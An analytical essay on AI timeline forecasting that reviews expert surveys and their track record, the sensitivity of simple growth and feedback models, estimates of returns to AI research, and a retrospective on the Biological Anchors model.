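FRI corrected the wording in its paper. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, defended asking how the panel will vote, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but FRI can count the votes and score the forecasts. He added that a panelist who will always say "rapid" can still tell researchers something useful about what everyone else will say. titotal agreed that questions that can be scored are valuable, but wanted FRI to also ask panelists directly for their own probability. That seems the better design, since it adds only one question and separates what panelists believe will happen from how they expect the panel to vote.

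A commenter on titotal's post objected that the slow scenario is already ambitious, and gave its capabilities a chance of less than 0.1% by the end of 2030, partly because of the household robots. Panelists who expect less than that still have to choose "slow", because they must pick whichever of the three descriptions fits best. The 28% for slow progress therefore includes futures in which AI hardly improves at all. Software has moved much faster than robotics. By late 2026, AI agents often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is roughly what the slow scenario describes for 2030. If coding reaches the rapid description by then while robots still struggle with dishwashers, panelists will have to decide for themselves how much each should count.

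In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines could do every occupation was 69 years later than the median date for every task. Wording probably explains this gap too. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

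Later surveys have not settled on a date either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers of 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025 for a website called AI Digest. Half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Most came through the website's newsletter and social media posts, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. LEAP's eighth wave used what looks like an easier milestone, an AI that can outdo very good professionals at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates are about 20 years later despite the seemingly easier milestone, so the choice of respondents can affect the forecast more than the choice of milestone.

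The 2050 date in LEAP is also conditional. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is their median date for this if it happens at all. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (80% × 50%). Experts also gave a 75% conditional chance by 2065, which makes the overall chance about 60% by then and puts the 50% point in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people, but it suggests that the panel's overall median is later than 2050, which readers could easily miss if the date is quoted without its condition.

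### How the forecasts have scored

The longest record comes from a tournament that FRI ran in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, outcomes are available for 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had given fairly low probabilities to the AI progress that then happened:

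| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasters underestimated all four results, but these aren't independent mistakes, because they all involved better language models. General pessimism about technology wasn't the cause, since the same forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

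Forecasts over a single year have been better. Epoch AI compared the median answers of its 421 forecasters, most of whom answered around the start of 2025, with what had happened by the end of the year:

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
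| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some of the starting scores were already out of date, because OpenAI had announced much better results from its o3 model. Even so, this crowd did well on questions about benchmarks, but much less well on questions about money and public opinion. Questions of the second kind matter more for forecasting TAI, because it is defined by its effects on society.

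LEAP's long-range questions are still open, but some of the answers can already be compared with events. In 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 75% of the three easier tiers of FrontierMath by the end of 2030. QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, so AI has almost certainly passed the experts' figure more than four years early. The median expert also gave a 20% chance that, by the end of 2030, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open problems that each carry a $1 million prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. LEAP's question may stay formally open for a while, because it needs a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. One event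 with a forecast probability of 20% would prove little by itself, but together with the FrontierMath result it suggests that the panel expected much slower progress in mathematics than has occurred.

Something similar happened over a few weeks in 2026. LEAP asked about AI models' time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of human work, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures it for each new model. When LEAP's eighth survey wave opened, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

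### What averaging and scoring can fix

There is good evidence for averaging forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. Individual experts and superforecasters did no better than two simple rules, which were to assume no change or to extend the current trend. The median forecast was slightly more accurate than the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow trends, which suit such rules. On the AI benchmarks, however, assuming no change would have failed badly.

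Averaging forecasts reduces the errors that people make independently, but not the ones they share. Suppose each forecaster is typically off by 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 forecasters is typically off by one point. If half of the variance in the errors comes from a shared source, the average is typically off by about seven points, and adding more forecasters hardly helps.

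Surveys can create shared errors of this kind. When LEAP asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist by 2030, it gave everyone a current figure of 2%. A later version of the study behind that figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. In the AI Digest survey, the $4.7 billion starting point for revenue used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI thinks this explains only part of the underestimate, because many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple and it grew almost fivefold. AI experts also read many of the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, so a panel of 339 provides far fewer than 339 independent opinions.

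Consistency checks help with the problems Tetlock found. Karger and colleagues checked whether each person's scenario probabilities summed to one and whether their forecasts for the three scenarios were compatible with their overall forecast. They then let people whose answers failed a check revise them. The group results changed little, which suggests that these contradictions were not driving them.

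Scoring is valuable because precise questions with a named judge make it possible to find out who was wrong. The record above exists only because researchers wrote such questions years ago. But scores on short-range questions haven't yet shown whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risks of this century. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected them later. The two groups can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about how far high scores are from TAI. More evidence will come in 2030, when further questions from the tournament resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

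None of these surveys supplies the probabilities for a tree like Qureshi's. LEAP's scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, so they don't separate her pathways, which are different ways of getting there. Rapid progress by 2030 could come from compute scaling, automated research or both, and the panel's answers would look the same. The tree needs conditional judgments, such as how likely automated research is to speed up progress once it begins. METR (2025) and FRI collected similar judgments in a pilot study, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely a rapid acceleration from automated AI research would be after each of several hypothetical test results for AI systems. With 18 participants, the study is too small to settle those probabilities, but a larger panel could answer the same kind of question for each branch of the tree.

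## Why do small changes in a simple model's inputs move its date by years?

A tree of scenarios contains no dates, even when experts have supplied every probability in it. To get a date, a forecaster has to estimate how fast something is growing and how far it still has to go. Qureshi found her own attempt at a model wildly sensitive to its inputs and never published it. Even a model with only two inputs can give dates that differ by years, and with so few inputs it is easier to see why.

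### A gap and a growth rate

Suppose that effective compute (the computing power used for training, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) grows by the same factor every year until it reaches the level that some milestone needs. Then:

years to the milestone = log(required level / current level) / log(yearly growth factor)

The table gives the answer in years for three gaps and three growth rates.

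| Gap still to close | 3x a year | 5x a year | 10x a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000-fold | 10.5 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Millionfold | 12.6 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| Ten-millionfold | 14.7 | 10.0 | 7.0 |

A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 2.1 years at the slowest of these rates, 1.4 years at the middle one and one year at the fastest. This shift is the same whatever the size of the gap, but an error in the growth rate matters more when the gap is larger. The slowest and fastest rates give dates 6.6 years apart with a millionfold gap and 3.3 years apart with a thousandfold gap. The date depends on the logarithm of the requirement, which reduces the effect of errors in the requirement, but some of those errors are very large. Biological Anchors, a well-known forecast from 2020, spreads its estimate of the requirement over many factors of ten.

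The growth rates in the table are plausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists published estimates of how fast AI algorithms are becoming more efficient. They range from 1.5x a year for small systems to 10x a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole process. If better algorithms alone had to close a millionfold gap, it would take 34 years at 1.5x a year and six years at 10x. If training compute also grew by 4.5x a year, in line with its growth since 2010, it would take 7.2 years and 3.6 years. Disagreement about algorithmic progress therefore shifts the date far more when a forecast relies on software alone.

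### When better software speeds up its own improvement

The gap model keeps the growth rate constant, which rules out recursive improvement. To include it, let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI systems get out of a fixed amount of computing power. The simplest equation with feedback is:

dS/dt = k S^p

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and k sets the initial pace. The exponent p measures the feedback: when S rises by 1%, the speed of improvement rises by about p%. If S starts at 1, the time it takes to reach a level M is:

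years = ln(M) / k, if p = 1

years = (M^(1−p) − 1) / ((1−p) k), for any other p

With k = 0.5 a year, software grows about 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold in the first year for every value of p in this table.

| p | Years to the first thousandfold rise | Years to the next thousandfold rise | Growth rate after the first rise, compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 46 | 368 | 0.13 times |
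| 0.9 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 times |
| 1 | 13.8 | 13.8 | the same |
| 1.1 | 10 | 5.0 | 2 times |
| 1.3 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 7.9 times |

The growth rate of S is k S^(p−1), so as software improves, growth slows if p is below 1, stays exponential at a steady rate if p is exactly 1, and speeds up if p is above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* borrows the names "fizzle" and "foom" for the slowing and accelerating cases. In the accelerating case, the equation makes S infinite after 1/((p−1)k) years, which is 20 years for p = 1.1 and 6.7 years for p = 1.3. Real software can't improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* caps its efficiency, and progress in their model slows as software approaches the cap.

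Watching software improve for a few years would reveal little about p, because the curves start out almost identical. After one year, S has reached 1.63 if p is 0.9 and 1.67 if p is 1.1, and nobody can measure software progress that finely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so efficiency could have grown by a factor of anywhere from 1.8 to 6.3 a year. By the time the curves were far enough apart to distinguish, much of the period being forecast would be over.

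### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers therefore try to estimate p from the history of research. They usually start from a law proposed by the economist Charles Jones, in which the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Here E is research effort, A is efficiency, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. λ measures how much a larger effort helps at any one time, and is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a review of earlier studies that found this duplication effect fairly strong.

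If AI systems running on a fixed stock of computers do all the research, research effort is proportional to efficiency. Jones's law then becomes the feedback equation, with p = 1 + λ − β. The returns to research, r = λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. When r is above 1, p is also above 1.

Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers record how much each change improves its play, and Epoch AI used the number of tests they ran as a measure of research effort. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Epoch AI's central estimates for four other areas of software were above 1, but each relied on a single average growth rate, and none was significantly different from 1.

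Two papers from Forethought are more favourable to acceleration. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, once AI had automated AI research, but they call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates for Epoch AI by counting published papers in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Tadepalli compared these results with a new estimate based mainly on the falling cost of running AI models.

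| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

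Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, and Ho and Whitfill, who produced it, don't put much trust in it. They measured research effort by counting papers about language, which misses ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that most language models now use. They also had only an average rate of progress, which they had to assume was constant. When they measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and compute instead, their figures implied an r of about 0.96. Both measures come from years when people did nearly all the research. In an intelligence explosion, research effort would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, which nobody has observed.

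Knowing r precisely would not be enough to determine the date, because p = 1 + β(r − 1) also depends on β. With k = 0.5 again and β = 1, a thousandfold rise in software takes 159 years at one end of Tadepalli's range for r and 1.3 years at the other. With β = 0.3, it takes 26 years and 4.2 years. Both values of β are within the range that METR uses in a simple timeline model of its own.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the feedback more directly, by asking how much each gain in AI capability adds to research productivity. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining only if each extra point on the index makes research about 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive in early 2026, after a rise of 16 points on the index, which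 works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the effect, but that the gain per point is increasing.

This conclusion depends on the 15% threshold, which assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If we use the 10x estimate from their own list and change nothing else, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the engineers' 9% is enough for acceleration.

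### Can research labour replace compute?

These calculations mostly treat research as a matter of thinking, but AI researchers also need computers to run experiments. If the number of automated researchers grows while the number of computers stays the same, the researchers may have to wait for results. How much this slows them down depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more or better thinking can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

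Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year.

One version of the analysis used raw computing power as the research input and found an elasticity of 2.58, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes. The other used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. It found an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that labour can hardly replace experiments.

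Both answers come from the same pattern, in which the companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute over the decade. Raw compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, and buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are usually substituting it for something else. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. When the share spent on something rises along with its price, the buyers usually can't do without it.

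Better data might not settle which version is right, because the choice depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction would matter little if it had stayed constant, but they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the fraction changed. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar. Both also worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

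The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute has a large effect on the feedback equation. With λ = β = 0.5, k = 0.5 and a fixed stock of computers, p is 1 if labour can easily replace compute, and a thousandfold rise in software takes 13.8 years. If the elasticity is below 1, extra researchers eventually stop helping, p falls to 0.5, and the same rise takes 122 years. An elasticity of exactly 1 gives a result in between. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, which in this case would cut labour's effect to a third, lower p to 0.67 and give 54 years. It would also divide all their estimates of r by three, putting them all below 1. Companies are adding compute quickly, so these figures only illustrate how much the result depends on the elasticity.

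### Finding out which input matters

Modellers in other fields have long had methods for this problem. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish uncertainty analysis, which estimates how uncertain a prediction is, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible for that uncertainty. People often confuse the two.

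The most common way to test a model's sensitivity is to change one input at a time. In the gap model, a forecaster might start from a millionfold gap and 5x growth, which gives 8.6 years. Changing only the gap moves the answer between 7.2 and 10.0 years, and changing only the growth rate moves it between 6.0 and 12.6. These results are easy to interpret, but the method misses the shortest and longest times, 5.0 and 14.7 years, which are in the corners of the table, where both inputs differ from their central values.

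With more inputs, changing one at a time misses almost all of the possible combinations. Ten inputs with three values each make 59,049 combinations, and this method tests 21 of them. Saltelli and colleagues explain the problem geometrically. If each input is a dimension of a cube, the tested points all lie within the largest ball that fits inside it. That ball fills about half of the cube in three dimensions, but only 0.25% in ten.

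Modellers can instead change all the inputs together, usually by drawing each one at random from a range of plausible values and running the model thousands of times. The results form a distribution, which shows how uncertain the prediction is. To find out where the uncertainty comes from, modellers can then calculate a variance-based index for each input. This is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input's true value.

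If all nine combinations in the gap table are equally likely, the growth rate has an index of 82% and the gap has an index of 17%. The remaining 1% or so comes from their interaction, because the effect of the gap depends on the growth rate. A forecaster with a month for research should spend most of it on the growth rate.

Tadepalli used this method to study whether AI research could accelerate on its own with fixed compute. In the model, this requires that AI take over new research tasks quickly enough and that the compute needed to run it fall quickly enough. Tadepalli drew six inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether acceleration occurs, and learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency progress and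 the other inputs. Acceleration occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and almost never in the fifth with the slowest. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't a probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on input ranges that the available evidence supports only loosely. The variance shares depend on those ranges too, but they still help show what to measure next.

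METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents an eight-parameter model, a simplified relative of the AI Futures Model. Its author, Thomas Kwa, varied one parameter at a time across its range while drawing the others at random. Most of the change in the median date came from two parameters, β and how much better AI must become to automate a larger share of research. The median stayed at 2036 or earlier unless one of these was near the top of its range or both were high.

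### Three faults with different remedies

A forecast's sensitivity to one uncertain input may accurately reflect the world. If progress depends on whether p is 0.9 or 1.1, and nobody knows which, a narrow forecast would be wrong. Forecasters can publish a wide range until they can measure p better. But sometimes the sensitivity comes from the form of the equation. The feedback table keeps p constant while software improves a thousandfold, which exaggerates small differences in p. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of AI development much more than others, which could produce spurts of growth that end when the slower parts limit overall progress.

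A model can also respond too little to its inputs, which is harder to notice. When p is 1.3, a thousandfold improvement in software takes 5.8 years, a millionfold improvement takes 6.6 years, and no improvement of any size takes more than 6.7. The equation makes the difficulty of the problem almost irrelevant, so a forecaster who doesn't know how good software must become for TAI would get nearly the same date whatever they assumed, and might mistake this for robustness. One version of *AI 2027*'s timeline model has a curve of this type, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

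An input can also have little effect for a good reason. In METR's model, the relative importance of labour and compute hardly affects the date. Kwa explains that both are growing fast, so progress is rapid either way. That explanation depends on compute continuing to grow. With a fixed stock of computers, as in the calculation with λ and β, the importance of labour changes the date by decades. A modeller who finds that an input seems not to matter should be able to explain why, and when it would matter.

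Intervals can also be too narrow when the modeller holds an uncertain input fixed. In the gap model, fixing growth at 5x a year gives a range of 7.2 to 10.0 years, while letting it vary gives 5.0 to 14.7. Kwa considers measuring algorithmic progress one of the two main uncertainties behind timelines, yet the METR model always starts with software improving at 5x a year. It also uses only one projection each for compute and the number of human researchers. The spread of its dates therefore leaves out some of the uncertainty about how fast these three inputs will grow.

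Treating inputs as independent can have a similar effect. If the three gaps and three growth rates are independent and equally likely, the longest time in the table, 14.7 years, has a one in nine chance. If large gaps always go with slow growth, perhaps because both follow from AI being harder than people think, that chance rises to one in three, and so does the chance of 5.0 years. Large gaps could instead go with fast growth, if a larger gap led companies to invest more. The range would then shrink to between 7.0 and 10.5 years, and assuming independence would have made it too wide.

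Averaging can hide disagreement as well. Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency progress, which range from about 9% a year to 3.2x a year. The lowest counts only improvements that work at any scale of computing. It received a sixth of the weight in the average, but the combined distribution is so narrow that rates near it almost never appear in the simulation. If each draw instead used one of the four estimates, chosen in proportion to its weight, a rough calculation shows that the returns to research would still exceed 1 in a little over half of the draws, but the lower end of the 95% interval would fall from 0.45 to below 0.1.

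Saltelli and colleagues also mention that when an honest analysis gives an inconveniently wide range, modellers may be tempted to narrow it by adjusting the uncertainty of the inputs until the result looks more useful.

### Does more detail help?

Someone unhappy with a simple model will want to add what it leaves out, which in a timeline model might be electricity supply, training data, chip factories and government policy. Each addition makes the model more realistic but also adds inputs that someone has to estimate.

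Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) studied this trade-off in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, which covers models that nobody can check against data. They generated more than two million artificial models and found that adding parameters and interactions usually made the output more uncertain. The effect depended on the number of influential parameters and how strongly they interacted, because a parameter with little influence adds little uncertainty.

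One of their examples is radioactive waste leaking from a store, first through a barrier, then through rock and finally into drinking water. The number of influential parameters rose from one to six along the way, and the predictions became less certain at each stage. They concluded that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the barrier, which models can predict fairly well, rather than the dose people eventually receive. AI forecasters could similarly predict when AI will automate a specific kind of research, and treat its effects on society as a separate and much less certain question.

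Estimates of how much water a crop needs also show that a simple model's precision can be false. Modellers can choose between about 50 formulas for evaporation, and two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two or more. Most modellers pick one. When Puy and colleagues let the choice of formula vary, they added only one influential parameter, but the output became much more uncertain. Using a single formula had hidden that uncertainty. Timeline modellers face the same kind of choice between Whitfill and Wu's two versions of the research input, and a model that uses only one of them will look more certain than it should.

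According to a 2022 article for The Conversation about this research, modellers who say that extra detail makes their estimates more accurate bear the burden of proof. Suppose a forecaster replaces a direct guess at the gap, which is typically wrong by a factor of ten, with the product of four separate estimates. If each estimate is also typically wrong by a factor of ten, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 100. At 5x growth a year, this doubles the typical error in the date from 1.4 to 2.9 years. To match the direct guess's accuracy, the forecaster would need to know each of the four numbers to within a factor of about three.

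## Can one badly estimated number spoil a forecast? The case of Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors was the best-known timeline model of the early 2020s. Researchers have since measured several of its inputs, and one turned out to be badly wrong. Cotra had said it was the input she had studied least.

Open Philanthropy asked Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative model, and compared this with how much developers would be able to afford each year. This is the calculation with a gap and a growth rate, but Cotra put much more work into estimating both numbers. The blogger Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, summarised the result in his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, as a 10% chance of TAI by 2031,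 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Six guesses about the compute needed

Cotra measured compute in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Nobody knew how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model, so she made six biology-based estimates, called anchors, and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be right.

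| Anchor | Assumption about training | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A model can learn about as efficiently as a growing child | 5% |
| Short horizon | A neural network gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | The amount of training data depends on the size of the human genome | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A neural network gets useful feedback within hours or days | 30% |
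| Long horizon | A neural network gets useful feedback within months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as animals' brains performed during evolution | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes more than any anchor predicts | 10% |

The three horizon anchors assume a network that uses about ten times as much computation per second as a human brain. They share a formula:

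training compute = compute per second of experience × seconds of experience per piece of feedback × pieces of feedback needed

If feedback takes ten times as long to arrive, training takes ten times as much compute. Cotra thought the delay could plausibly be anything from one second to several years, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, the median compute requirements were about 10^32 FLOP for the short horizon, 10^34 for the medium horizon, 10^37 for the long horizon and 10^28 for the lifetime anchor.

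Cotra chose the weights by judgment. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, partly because AI systems need far more examples than people do, and partly because a company would probably have trained a transformative model already if training one were that cheap. She assumed that TAI would not arrive this century if none of the anchors was high enough.

### The growth rate she had studied least

The other half of the model projected how fast affordable compute would grow. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double about every two years after that until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. She also expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to reduce the computation needed.

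She based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much compute each of six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The last one needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7x a year.

Cotra then assumed slower progress than this for TAI, because researchers could optimise directly for the image benchmark but not for a transformative model that did not yet exist. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" here and expected many readers to change her figure. Of her forecasting model's four main components, she wrote, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

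Those warnings appear in Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which compares Cotra's assumptions with later measurements. Effective compute grew about 10.7x a year, while Cotra had expected 3.6x. Algorithms became 3x as efficient each year, not about 1.3x as she had assumed. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were fairly accurate, but she did not account for companies letting training runs go on for longer.

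Alexander puts the distance to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10^12. At constant rates, the division is:

12 / log10(3.6) = 21.6 years

12 / log10(10.7) = 11.7 years

We can correct one input at a time to see how much of the difference comes from algorithms. Dividing 3.6x by the 1.3x from algorithmic progress leaves 2.8x for physical compute.

| Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to close the gap |
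| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8x (assumed) | 1.3x (assumed) | 3.6x | 21.6 |
| 3.6x (measured) | 1.3x (assumed) | 4.7x | 17.9 |
| 2.8x (assumed) | 1.7x (Hernandez and Brown) | 4.7x | 17.9 |
| 2.8x (assumed) | 3.0x (measured) | 8.3x | 13.0 |
| 3.6x (measured) | 3.0x (measured) | 10.7x | 11.7 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone removes more than eight of the ten years. Cotra's downward adjustment accounts for less than half of that. The rest arises because she started from a study whose estimate was already too low for this purpose. Measured algorithmic progress can vary tenfold depending on the task. The study measured progress on matching AlexNet's performance, an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, while the most capable systems still had a lot of room to improve.

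Counting from 2020, these constant rates give dates of about 2042 and 2032. Cotra's median was ten years later than the first date because she assumed growth would slow. Once spending reached its ceiling, it could grow only as fast as the economy. With her other assumptions, effective compute would then grow about 1.8x a year, so every further factor of ten would take four years.

### Rerunning the successor model

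Tom Davidson, who also worked on Forethought's estimates of the returns to AI research, published a successor to the model in 2023. Like the original, it estimates how far AI has to go and how fast it will get there, according to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Davidson added feedback, so that AI systems speed up later progress by automating some research and attracting investment. Alexander says this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

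Alexander takes his growth figures from a report card on Davidson's model that John Crox published in 2025. Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 when Crox reruns it with the measured growth rates. But besides raising the growth rates, Crox lowered the compute needed to automate the whole economy from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. The forecast he started from also put full automation in 2040 rather than 2043.

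| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
| --- | --- |
| Original inputs | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox's overall estimate was about 2030, because he also considered slower scenarios. Faster growth was therefore responsible for only about half of the change.

The lower requirement is also much less certain than the growth rates. Crox guessed that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, but he considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible and admitted that the figure was hard to base on data. He combined this guess with Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes about a millionfold increase in effective compute. He called the change to the growth rates uncontroversial, but accepted that people could debate the change to the requirement.

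### How much did the anchors matter?

Most critics of Biological Anchors attacked the anchors, which were easy to criticize. The evolution anchor, for example, requires an estimate of the total computation in the brains of every animal that ever lived, most of it in worms called nematodes. Alexander argues that the problems with the anchors hardly affected the result, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancelled out and keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would have given almost the same median.

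The arithmetic mostly supports him. Moving from the medium to the short horizon divides the requirement by 100, which brings the forecast forward by 3.6 years at Cotra's growth rate and 1.9 years at the measured one. Moving to the long horizon instead multiplies the requirement by 1,000, which delays the forecast by 5.4 and 2.9 years respectively. Correcting the growth rate brings the forecast forward by 9.9 years, a larger change than either change of horizon makes.

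However, the anchors mattered more for the spread of dates than for the median. The short and long horizons are nine years apart at Cotra's growth rate, and further apart in her actual model, where growth slows. Different weights could also have moved the median a long way. Cotra gave an 80% chance that the compute implied by the long horizon, or less, would be enough, but said she could see how someone might put it closer to one in three. With that weight, the median would have depended on the evolution anchor or on the chance that no anchor was high enough, and could have been after 2100.

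Alexander also thinks events have ruled out the short horizon, since AI systems can already do tasks that take people much longer than a few seconds. He seems to confuse two meanings of "horizon". METR's time horizon is the length of task that a system can complete, while Cotra's is how long a system must act during training before it gets useful feedback. Her short-horizon anchor allows for systems that learn mostly from quick feedback and then do long tasks. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, so their success is, if anything, evidence for that anchor. Crox's revised requirement is also close to it, although he and Cotra used somewhat different milestones. If the short horizon was right, the model's central requirement was also about 100 times too high.

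### What the critics saw in advance

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model depended on one assumption, that Moore's law would keep making computation cheaper. With enough cheap computation, even an extremely wasteful method would eventually produce AI. He picked the wrong input, because chip prices turned out not to be the problem. But he also complained in passing that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things, and pointed out that her forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image recognition. Alexander credits him with seeing that a complicated model could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers.

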